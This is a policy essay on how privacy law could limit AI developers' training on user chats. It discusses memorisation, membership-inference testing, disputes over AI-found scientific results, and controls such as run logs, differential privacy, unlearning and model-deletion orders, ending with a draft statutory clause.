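Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, complains that it is unclear what AI companies mean when they say that data is "used to improve model performance". He gives three examples of what this might involve. A model might give a later user a secret key for a software service that slipped into someone's coding session. A competitor might learn about a company's plans because someone discussed them with ChatGPT. A person's partial solution to a famous mathematical problem might influence training, so that a later model helps somebody else solve it first. Training can affect people in each of these ways, but a rule about personal information doesn't apply to all three in the same way.

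The secret key is a case of memorisation, in which a model stores particular training text and can reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text. They checked 1,800 passages that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. One gave a person's name, postal address, email address and telephone number. GPT-2 had trained on public web pages, and newer developers filter their data more carefully, but the experiment showed that a model can retain a private person's details word for word. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a tax agency's standard letter is at greater risk than the one sentence about the woman's brother. When Willison asked about the problem, someone at OpenAI assured him that the company takes great pains to prevent it,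 but would not describe how.

A rule about personal information clearly applies when a model reproduces someone's personal information for a stranger. Regulators disagree about whether the model contains personal information before anyone prompts it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the relations between them. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain that data from it, deliberately or by accident. The Privacy Act defines personal information as information "recorded in any form", which seems broad enough to cover model weights from which someone can recover that information.

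The Canadian findings bear on this question but do not settle it. In the report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, Quebec's regulator considered that OpenAI continues to hold and use Quebec residents' information to support the functionality of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulator did not specify there whether OpenAI holds it in its datasets, in the models' weights, or in both.

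A model can also produce a fact about someone that was in none of its training data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. Similarly, if a user describes a neighbour who tires easily, sometimes sees double and has fallen twice, a chatbot may suggest multiple sclerosis because it has learned from many texts that these symptoms go together.

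The Canadian regulators treat this kind of output as personal information, since one of the issues they investigated was whether OpenAI took reasonable steps to make the information it *generates* about individuals accurate. A rule like section 7 could therefore apply to an inference about an identifiable neighbour. But we can tell almost nothing from the inference about where the model learned the connection. If a chatbot told the Montreal landlord that his tenant had multiple sclerosis, it might have memorised her friend's chat, or it might have inferred or guessed the illness from what the landlord typed, and the output could be identical in either case.

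Developers mostly want general skill from conversations. After training on thousands of requests for letters, a model writes better letters, and this skill is not information about anybody. The rule doesn't cover the skill, but it does cover the training that produced it if the text still identified someone. Similarly, a trainee who read patients' files without permission would have broken a privacy rule even if she remembered only how to write a clearer referral. An investigator has to prove that the developer trained the model on identifiable conversations, and the skill alone gives little indication of whose conversations it used.

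### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Someone outside the company can try to prove the use through membership inference. A model usually predicts text it was trained on a little better than similar text it hasn't seen. In the simplest test, an investigator runs the woman's chat through the model and averages the penalty, −log p, over the chat's tokens. A low average suggests the chat was in the training data, but an ordinary polite letter gets a low average even if the model never trained on it, because its words are easy to predict.

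A stronger method called LiRA corrects for how predictable the text is. The investigator trains many reference models, some on data that includes the chat and some on data that doesn't, and records how well each predicts the chat. This gives one range of scores for models trained on the chat and another for the rest. The investigator then checks which range better fits the score of the model under investigation.

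Training so many models is expensive, so researchers had mostly tested LiRA on small models or used cheaper methods on large ones. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. LiRA worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes and colleagues also noted that the cheaper methods had proved brittle, with success rates close to chance.

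Those models had only been pre-trained, whereas developers usually train on conversations during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may repeat the same small dataset several times, which should make its contents easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for fine-tuned models that works by examining a text in short windows. In its comparison, the older tests still did little or no better than guessing.

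To judge how far to trust one positive result, an investigator needs the test's true-positive rate (the share of used chats it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of unused chats it flags by mistake), rather than its AUC. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag about 6 percent of the used chats. Real scores may not follow such curves, so this is a rough guide.

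Suppose, then, that a test has a true-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and that the investigator thinks the developer trained on 10 percent of chats like the woman's. Out of 1,000 such chats, 100 were used and 900 were not. The test flags 5 of the 100 and 9 of the 900. Only 5 of the 14 flagged chats were really used:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.014 ≈ 36%

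A positive result raises the probability from 10 to about 36 percent. That might justify more questions, but it does not meet the civil standard of "more likely than not." To meet that standard with this test, the investigator would need other evidence that already put the probability above about 17 percent. A negative result changes the probability even less, from 10 to 9.6 percent, so a developer could not use it to clear itself.

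Testing many chats helps, but not much for one person. With 200 chats from the woman, the test would flag about 2 on average if the developer used none of them and about 2.8 if it used 10 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator with 100,000 chats from people who had opted out would expect about 1,000 flags if the developer had respected their choice and about 1,400 if it had trained on a tenth of them. This difference is far too large to be chance, so the regulator could show that a breach had probably happened, but not whose chats were involved. It would need to know the false-positive rate very accurately, however, since a true rate of 1.4 percent would produce the same 1,400 flags with no breach.

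The investigator also faces practical obstacles. She needs the text of the chat, ideally as the developer stored it after filtering, the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which a company may not reveal, and reference models that resemble the company's own. OpenAI refused to let the Canadian regulators examine its systems. If the developer trained only on the reply, a test of the woman's message may find nothing. And if thousands of people pasted in the same letter from the tax agency, a positive result for the letter may be due to someone else's copy.

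### Reward models, synthetic text and successors

The investigator may not know which model to test, because a developer can use a model trained on conversations to make other products. Each step makes the original conversation harder for her to recognise.

| Product | How a conversation can influence it | What an investigator could find in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Someone rates a reply from the conversation | Scores for replies, but normally no text |
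| Synthetic text | A model trained on the conversation writes new examples | Perhaps a memorised detail, otherwise nothing about an identifiable person |
| Distilled model | A model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate the first model's replies | Perhaps a detail that those replies repeated |
| Successor | The developer reuses the old dataset, or starts from the old model or its replies | Possibly memorised text, most plausibly if the developer reused the dataset |

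The legal position can change when a model trained on chats generates synthetic text. Suppose a model trained on the woman's chat writes a practice letter from an invented man who filed late because he was caring for his sister. The letter is not about an identifiable person, so a purpose limit on personal information doesn't cover its further use, even if her chat inspired the letter. If the letter keeps the brother's street and the month of his hospital stay, it may still identify him. A developer that trains a successor model only on such letters can truthfully say it didn't train that model on users' chats, although the chats influenced it.

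Work on subliminal learning from 2025 makes this path look more significant. Cloud and co-authors gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to be obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes acquired the trait and, when asked for its favourite animal, could give replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also found it in an open-weight Qwen model. Another team found it in Google's Gemma.

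A developer can search a synthetic dataset for names and illnesses and find none, but the dataset may still carry some influence from the model that generated it. This is a concern for anyone policing reuse, because reading the data would not reveal that influence.

The experiments do not show that personal information passes from teacher to student this way, because they tested whether students picked up preferences and bad behaviour, not whether they could recover a private detail from unrelated numbers. A liking for cats can affect everything the teacher writes, while the friend's diagnosis is one fact that may have appeared only once in a model's training data. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It may be narrower still, because the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights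 instead of the whole model. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to the OpenAI results.

### The enzyme that two groups found

Two disputes in September 2026 tested how much outsiders can learn when they suspect that their own material influenced a model. One began with a biology result. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and found the system in viruses that infect bacteria, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. The new system's function was still unknown.

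Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had studied the same enzymes with University of Copenhagen colleagues, recognised the finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) presents both sides. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. The team used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what they shared.

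Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the press coverage that settled the question. Anthropic's documents differ on how much people guided the work. In its announcement, the company wrote that its scientists had only supplied the initial prompt and done the lab work, but in the technical report, it wrote that they had also directed the later analysis.

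Anthropic's denial is broad, and an outsider can't check it. The company's consumer terms have allowed training on chats since 2025 unless the user opts out, but permission to train doesn't show that Anthropic used those chats for this model. Business accounts have different terms, and Bot Mutiny doesn't specify which kind of account the Copenhagen team had.

The match also has ordinary explanations. The repeats are in DNA that anyone with the right database can search, and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many in the field knew about these systems. Two groups searching the same DNA may well find the same thing, so the similarity is weak evidence that one learned from the other.

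### The Navier–Stokes proof

The other dispute concerned the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work.

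Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year. On 15 August, they had solved one for the simpler Euler equations, also with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he was suspicious because he knew of hardly anyone else using this approach. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts or had access to them. OpenAI staff told him the model did not look up user data. He wrote that when he asked again about training, "I did not get an answer." He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

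OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release and had not accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

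The two statements are compatible. The second covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the collaboration, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. If OpenAI's training data stopped at a certain date, the company could exclude everything later without looking for any particular user's chats. Older chats are harder to rule out, because once a developer has separated chats from accounts, it can't look up whether a given person's chats are in the training set. If it still had the dataset, it might search for distinctive sentences from the drafts, but it could miss data that someone had rewritten or summarised. The Canadian regulators counted separating chats from accounts as a privacy safeguard, and it does protect users from curious employees, but it also makes Buckmaster's question harder for a company to answer.

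The mathematical evidence is also inconclusive. OpenAI says that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the official problem, including those that allow an outside force, so they could have reached the forced version without any hint. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result used no outside force. Scientific American (2026) reported that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. His denial answers a charge of copying, but doesn't address whether the models were trained on that material. The magazine also noted that the sources of an AI system's mathematical ideas are notoriously hard to trace.

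Information can also spread without passing through a model. OpenAI started the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. No limit on training data would have prevented information from spreading this way. Knowing that a solution probably exists can be enough to justify spending heavily on the search. Willison thinks this is what happened, and compares it to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone's agents to find it.

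Even proof that the drafts were in the training data would not show that they affected the result. To test that, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without them and run the search again, probably several times, because a search by thousands of agents would go differently each time. Live Science reported OpenAI's estimate that one such effort would cost a customer $15 million, excluding the cost of training the second model. A rule that made complainants prove influence on a particular result would be almost impossible to enforce. Under section 7, they don't have to, because an unauthorised use of personal information breaches it whether or not the use affected a result.

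However, neither dispute clearly supports such a rule. A virus's DNA and a proof about fluids are not information about an identifiable person, although a log linking them to a scientist's account is. Mestre and Buckmaster mainly had reason to worry about credit for their ideas, which a privacy statute does little to protect. But they could investigate far more easily than most people whose details end up in a chat. They knew what they had typed and roughly when, they had a published result to compare it with, and reporters pressed the companies for answers. The friend in Montreal doesn't know that the chat about her exists, and if it made a later model slightly better at writing to landlords, she would see nothing to complain about.

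## How the rule could be enforced before, during and after training

A regulator can't rely on complaints to enforce a limit on the use of conversation data, because people like the friend in Montreal will never see how the data is used. It needs controls that either prevent breaches of the limit or leave evidence of them. Controls that act before training are generally the most reliable, because each conversation is still a separate piece of text that the developer can find, read and delete.

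### Labels and separate stores

A purpose label is a tag, stored with a piece of data, that lists what the holder may do with the data. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) applied this idea to published datasets by proposing the Montreal Data License, a standard set of permissions covering both the data and models trained on it. Under its research permission, for example, someone could reuse a trained model for research but could not give third parties access to it.

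Labels on a chat would record the permitted purposes, the notice the user saw, and the date and time of any consent, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already expects federal officials to document. The software that assembles training datasets would then reject any text not labelled for training. Each message should have its own label, so that if the woman in Halifax reopened an old chat after the terms had changed, her earlier messages would keep the earlier limits.

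Ratings need separate labels too. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* compared five chatbots and found that, on at least two, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down could override a user's training opt-out for the whole conversation. He recommends that no feedback click have this effect.

Labels would catch careless breaches, such as an engineer copying a month of logs without checking anyone's settings. They would not stop someone who can edit the labels, and they can disappear when a model summarises or rewrites the text, unless the new version keeps the old label. They also record only the user's choice, so the friend's diagnosis would be labelled according to the man's settings.

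Withdrawal of consent is harder to enforce. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it stored training chats, already separated from accounts, for up to three years. If a user withdrew consent in the second year, nobody could tell which chats were theirs. A developer could replace each account name with a random code and have a separate team keep the list that matches codes to accounts, for use only when someone withdraws. That list would be a privacy risk, but without it the developer can't apply a withdrawal to chats already in a training dataset.

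A developer can also store sensitive chats separately. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising, quick deletion and very little human access. Unlike a temporary chat, it could remember a user's medical history between sessions, but only inside the sealed area. As evidence that such a system is feasible, he cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple designed so that its servers can't retain a request after answering it. Not retaining chats at all is the strongest protection available, because it leaves the developer with no text to train on.

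A sealed area works only if the user chooses it. The man in Montreal, who wanted a letter about a flat, would probably have typed his request into the ordinary chat window.

### Filters for identifiers

The next control is filtering personal information out of the text, and OpenAI's filters are the best-documented example. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI used another company's tool, which removed only certain identifiers. It has since replaced that tool with its own. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, OpenAI described the new tool as using context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. The tool could therefore mask a politician's home telephone number and keep the office number. It may also leave a mention of an illness in the text but mask the name that links it to someone.

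The 98 to 99 percent detection rate that OpenAI reported came with a false-positive rate of 3 to 6 percent, so the tool also masked some harmless text. In a second test, on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts labelled by professional annotators, OpenAI reported that the tool's results largely matched the annotators' labels and were far better than the old tool's.

A small miss rate matters more for a long message. Suppose the woman's tax letter contains ten identifiers, and the tool has a 1 to 2 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 10 to 18 percent. The tests also measure whether the tool finds identifiers, which is easier than making a person unrecognisable.

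OpenAI ran these tests itself. A regulator could check the results by writing its own invented chats, keeping them secret until the test, and having the company run them through the filter. It could also ask people who know a town or a workplace whether they recognise anyone in the filtered text.

### A public register with advance notice

A developer could maintain a register of how it uses conversation data, similar to the federal index of personal information banks for government files. Each entry would list the purpose of one use, the kinds of chats involved, the models they will train and how long the developer will keep the chats.

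Unlike federal institutions, developers should have to notify the regulator before a new use starts. Otherwise, a developer may have already trained a model on the chats by the time the regulator reads the notice. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires program managers to report any unlisted use to the head of their institution. A developer's engineers would need a similar duty to report to the company's privacy officer, who may otherwise find out late.

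A register would show when a developer had expanded a purpose without announcing it, and it would give users one text to read instead of OpenAI's six documents. It wouldn't show uses that the developer left out, and vague entries would make it ineffective, as Canada Post's few words about mailing lists showed. Developers may also object to the work of keeping one. When the regulators asked for more detail about training data, OpenAI replied that identifying its sources in detail would burden companies and do little to help individuals. The OPC agreed that a complete list of sources was unnecessary and asked for the main categories. A register of uses should be much easier to produce than a list of websites, since a company probably has only dozens of uses for its chats.

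### Logs of training runs

Once training begins, the most useful record is a log of the datasets used in each run. The developer would also record the starting model, the finished model, the filter version and a hash of every dataset. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would log reward models and synthetic text in the same way, so that an investigator could trace a dataset into later products.

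With labels and logs together, a developer could tell Buckmaster whether his drafts had been in a training dataset without working out what the model learned from them. OpenAI told the regulators that it had no record of which pieces of data changed which weights, but a run log only has to list file names. OpenAI probably has much of this information already. It said it kept old datasets partly to repeat training runs on known data and to examine how the data affected the results, and it could hardly do either without knowing which data it had used.

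A dishonest developer could leave a dataset out of the log. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. A verifier then reruns the training between some of these copies on the logged data and checks whether the weights match. Hardware introduces small differences between runs, so the verifier has to allow some mismatch, and a handful of hidden chats might go undetected. The verifier also needs the data, the code and enough computing power, all of which the developer controls.

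### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that only one contains the woman's message. A training procedure M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible finished models:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value is stronger. δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main bound fails. If δ is zero, studying the finished model can change someone's estimate of the odds that a particular user's message was in the data by a factor of at most e^ε.

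Suppose an investigator initially sees a 10 percent chance that the developer used the message, which is odds of 1 to 9. If ε is 1, the odds can rise by a factor of about 2.7, which brings the probability to 23 percent at most. If ε is 10, they can rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the probability could reach 99.96 percent. An ε of 10 therefore guarantees very little protection, although a model trained with it may leak far less in practice than the bound allows.

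Developers usually achieve this by having the training software shrink any gradient above a set limit and then add random noise to the total. In the earlier example of four chats, a limit of 0.3 would halve the woman's gradient of 0.6. Removing her chat could then change the total by no more than 0.3, and noise of at least that size makes it hard to detect whether her chat was included. (Real software applies the limit to all the weights together.) In a batch of thousands of chats, the same noise is small compared with the total, so the model can still learn what many chats have in common.

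The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If ε is 1 for each message and the woman sent ten, the basic guarantee for all ten together has an ε of 10, and the bound on what the model could reveal about her rises from 2.7-fold to 22,000-fold. To protect her as a person, a developer has to limit the combined effect of everything in her account, which is called user-level privacy. Even that would not fully protect the friend if several users mentioned her illness from separate accounts.

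Stronger privacy protection reduces a model's accuracy. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a one-billion-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google could not detect any memorised training text in it. But on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 40 percent for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google judged it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

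The trade-off should be smaller for chats, because a developer could pre-train a model in the ordinary way and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on conversations. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can protect all of a user's data together, on models with hundreds of millions of weights. Today's leading chatbots are far larger, so the trade-off at their scale is uncertain.

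Differential privacy would limit the harm from a breach of the rule, but it would also make the breach harder for an outsider to detect. The membership inference test in the earlier example flagged 5 percent of used chats and 1 percent of unused ones. Against a model trained with an ε of 1 for each chat, no test with that false-positive rate could flag more than about 2.7 percent of the used ones. A regulator that encourages private training therefore has to insist on run logs, because the model will provide even less evidence. Training on a user's chats after she refused still breaks the rule, even if the training is differentially private.

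### Unlearning

After training, the obvious remedy for a wrongly used chat is to remove what the model learned from it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and its partner regulators recommended that OpenAI do this for information it had collected without consent, or demonstrate why it could not. OpenAI told them that removal is "not currently feasible" for large language models, because each item of training data affects all the later training. The OPC eventually accepted blocking and filtering instead.

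OpenAI is right about how widely the effects spread, but its claim that models do not store copies of what they learned from is too strong, because models can memorise text. There is also one certain way to unlearn data, which is to retrain the model without it. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) by splitting a dataset into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 equal parts, removing one record means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But every answer then has to combine 20 weaker models, so the method is poorly suited to chatbots.

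Most unlearning research on language models looks for an approximation that takes less computation, often by training the model to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving its other abilities. Several results published in 2025 show that the effect can be shallow. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues tested models after storing their weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 percent after the weights were rounded to four bits. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding reversed the change.

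In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues recovered "forgotten" text by training models a little further on loosely related material. For example, a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books recited passages from them after training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter. A developer that made a model unlearn the woman's tax letter could accidentally undo the work by fine-tuning the model on other people's tax letters.

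Even complete removal can help expose the deleted data. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared a model from before unlearning with one retrained without the data, and used the differences to extract the deleted text. In some cases, this succeeded twice as often as earlier extraction methods. The attacker needs access to both models, so the risk arises mainly when developers publish their weights or let customers query an old model alongside its replacement.

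*Position: Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) acknowledges such doubts and accepts that differential privacy or further training may suit some legal duties better, but still argues for developing unlearning as a way to comply. Conversation data allows a more practical option. Chats normally enter training during fine-tuning, so a developer can keep a copy of the model from just before that stage and, if it has used chats wrongly, repeat only the later training. This is still expensive, especially now that developers spend more on the later stages, but much cheaper than retraining from scratch, and a regulator can check it from the run log.

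### Blocklists and retired models

OpenAI handles individual requests mainly with a blocklist. Once it has verified that a name or other detail belongs to the person asking, filters check users' prompts and the chatbot's replies for that detail and stop the system from answering if it appears. OpenAI also removes the detail from future training data. For public figures, it can now block a single fact, such as a home address, and leave the rest available.

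A blocklist would prevent some disclosures, but it would not undo the unauthorised training. The chatbot could still describe the friend without naming her, and OpenAI might be unable to verify a request from her. Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer", a fairly common name, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

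Retiring a model goes further because it ends every use of that model. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and its partners recorded that OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not use either as the base for its current models. The OPC treated this as ending the overbroad use of personal information in those models. But GPT-3.5 had been answering ChatGPT users for 20 months when it was retired, and the findings came out nearly two years after that. Developers replace their models so often that retiring one is little burden if it comes after an investigation of that length.

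The training data can also outlast the model. OpenAI keeps datasets it no longer uses in a locked archive to support the validity of past research. The OPC accepted this for lawfully collected data if OpenAI moves a dataset out of development as soon as it is no longer needed, uses it only for scientific integrity, regularly reviews whether to keep it, and continues to respect people's rights over it. Quebec's CAI wanted OpenAI to tell users specifically about the archive, or else destroy or anonymise their information. The archive has some value for enforcement because an investigator needs the old dataset to check a run log. An independent custodian could hold it for a fixed period and deny access to the engineers who train new models.

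### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further than the Canadian regulators by making companies delete models built on improperly used data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as certain photos and face data.

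The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, involved data more like user conversations. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million and delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

These orders take away what the company gained, and the FTC did not have to prove that any particular video had changed any particular result. But they depend on someone knowing which models were trained on which data, and both companies had fairly narrow products. Deleting a general chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because its training data wrongly included a few thousand chats would be disproportionate, and a regulator with no milder option might do nothing. Requiring the developer to return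 to the version from before fine-tuning would be a more credible threat. Neither remedy applies to a later model trained on the deleted model's replies unless the order also covers successors.

### What the Canadian regulators could not check

Most of these controls produce records inside the company, so their value depends on whether a regulator can see those records. OpenAI's refusal to let the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners examine its systems left gaps throughout their findings. The regulators could not verify that licensed data made up less than 1 percent of the pre-training datasets. OpenAI said it periodically reviewed how long it kept training data, but supplied no internal policies to support this. The regulators also did not have enough evidence to judge how OpenAI decides who counts as a public figure when someone asks for deletion.

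The OPC nevertheless settled the complaint and said it was relying on OpenAI's representations. OpenAI's quarterly reports must include corroborating evidence, which is better than assurances alone, but OpenAI chooses which evidence to include. PIPEDA lets the Commissioner compel testimony and records and enter business premises, but those powers are hard to use against a company whose engineers and computers are in another country.

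A new rule could allow companies to offer a chatbot in Canada only if they give the regulator access. The regulator's staff could choose training runs at random and watch the company's engineers compare the hashes in the log with the stored files. They would not need to take away a copy of the model or read users' chats in bulk. Security is a fair reason to control such a visit but not to refuse one, since banks and nuclear plants also have secrets and still admit inspectors.

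Regulators can also gather some evidence without the company's help. They could open ordinary accounts, opt out of training, and type in random sentences that exist nowhere else. If a later model consistently predicts those sentences better than similar ones the regulators never entered, the company has probably trained on them. Finding no difference would prove little, because a filter might have removed the sentences or the model might not have memorised them.

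### Limiting the purposes of the model itself

All of these controls start from the conversation, but a model can do harm without revealing anything about the people whose data trained it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to detect depression from patients' voices. The patients agree because they want better diagnosis. An insurer then obtains the model and uses it on people who call about a policy. European data protection law does not stop the transfer if the hospital has properly anonymised the data and the model, but it applies when the insurer assesses a particular caller.

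Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose allowing anyone to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to keep to those purposes and be able to prove what they were. Both limits would also apply to anonymous data. Developers would have to assess how others might misuse a model, and register it publicly if the risk was high. Before releasing the weights of a registered model, they would need a decision from a supervisory authority, which could require them to offer access through their own servers instead.

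The proposal fills a gap in a rule like section 7, which covers only personal information. A developer might train on thousands of well-filtered chats about debt and depression, then sell a tool that looks for signs of depression in job applicants' emails. No information about the Halifax woman or her brother would leak, but her chat would have helped build a tool that she might find repellent and that would harm the applicants.

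The limits are difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because the people who wrote its training text and the companies that collected it had many different purposes. Allowing only uses that fit the purpose of every source could rule out all uses, while allowing any use that fits the purpose of at least one source could permit almost anything. The developer could give the purpose as "general assistance", but that is as vague as "service improvement". The limits are easier to apply to conversation data, because the developer collected it directly and knows what it told users.

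Another objection is that nobody can foresee every use of a model when designing it. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) discussed this objection, noting that developers could fine-tune GPT-2 for many specialised tasks. It still favoured confining AI systems to purposes that companies had fully disclosed and people had agreed to. That would work for a hospital's diagnostic model, but users find new uses for a general chatbot every day.

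Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the European compatibility test because companies apply it to themselves, using criteria that tend to be "insubstantial and arbitrary". Yet their own proposed limits also allow people to reuse training data for "compatible" purposes. Registration and supervision would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether, say, writing software is compatible with answering personal questions. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see what most people do with them.

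For general-purpose models, a short list of prohibited uses would be easier to enforce than a complete list of permitted ones. A legislature could bar companies from using a model trained on conversations to infer someone's health or other sensitive facts for decisions about insurance, credit, housing or work. This ban would not cover many other harmful uses, but it would stop the insurer in the example. An investigator could also test for violations without deciding what a chatbot is for.

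### Section 7 rewritten for a developer

The draft below applies to conversation data that contains personal information, but clause 7 also covers models that contain none. The draft would add to PIPEDA's requirements without replacing any of them.

1. A developer may use a conversation only to provide the service the user asked for, for a use consistent with that purpose, for a purpose on a closed list, or with the user's express consent to that particular use. The list covers court orders, serious threats to life, fraud prevention and supervised research. The developer must not train a product on data it keeps or shares under the list.
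2. A use is consistent only if it is directly connected to the service and a reasonable person would have expected it when the user sent the message. Terms in a user agreement cannot change this.
3. Training is a separate purpose that needs express consent. The setting must be off until the user turns it on, the service must not depend on it, and rating a reply does not count as consent. The developer may train a classifier on flagged messages without consent if it removes identifying details and uses the classifier only to screen its own service.
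4. Before any training, the developer must remove whatever could identify people other than the user, or leave the conversation out.
5. The developer must enter each new use in a public register and notify the regulator at least 30 days before starting.
6. The developer must log the datasets in every training run and let the regulator inspect the logs, the data and the systems.
7. Nobody may use a model trained on conversations to infer sensitive facts about a person for a decision on insurance, credit, housing or work. The same applies to any model trained from it or on its output.
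8. A developer that trains a model in breach of these clauses must withdraw it, along with any model derived from it, and either delete them or retrain from a copy that predates the breach.

The closed list in the first clause has a precedent in section 7 of India's data protection act, which lists the uses allowed without consent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company in India that wants to train on customer data beyond the original consent must get fresh consent, anonymise the data or drop the plan. India also has a version of the consistent-use problem, because one item on its list covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose, and it is unsettled whether this extends to closely related purposes.

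| Clause | Evidence that would show compliance | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted uses | Purpose labels, and logs of who opened a chat and why | Developers could produce it now |
| 2. Expectations | Surveys of users from around the time of the message | Possible, but the OPC inferred expectations from wider use of AI |
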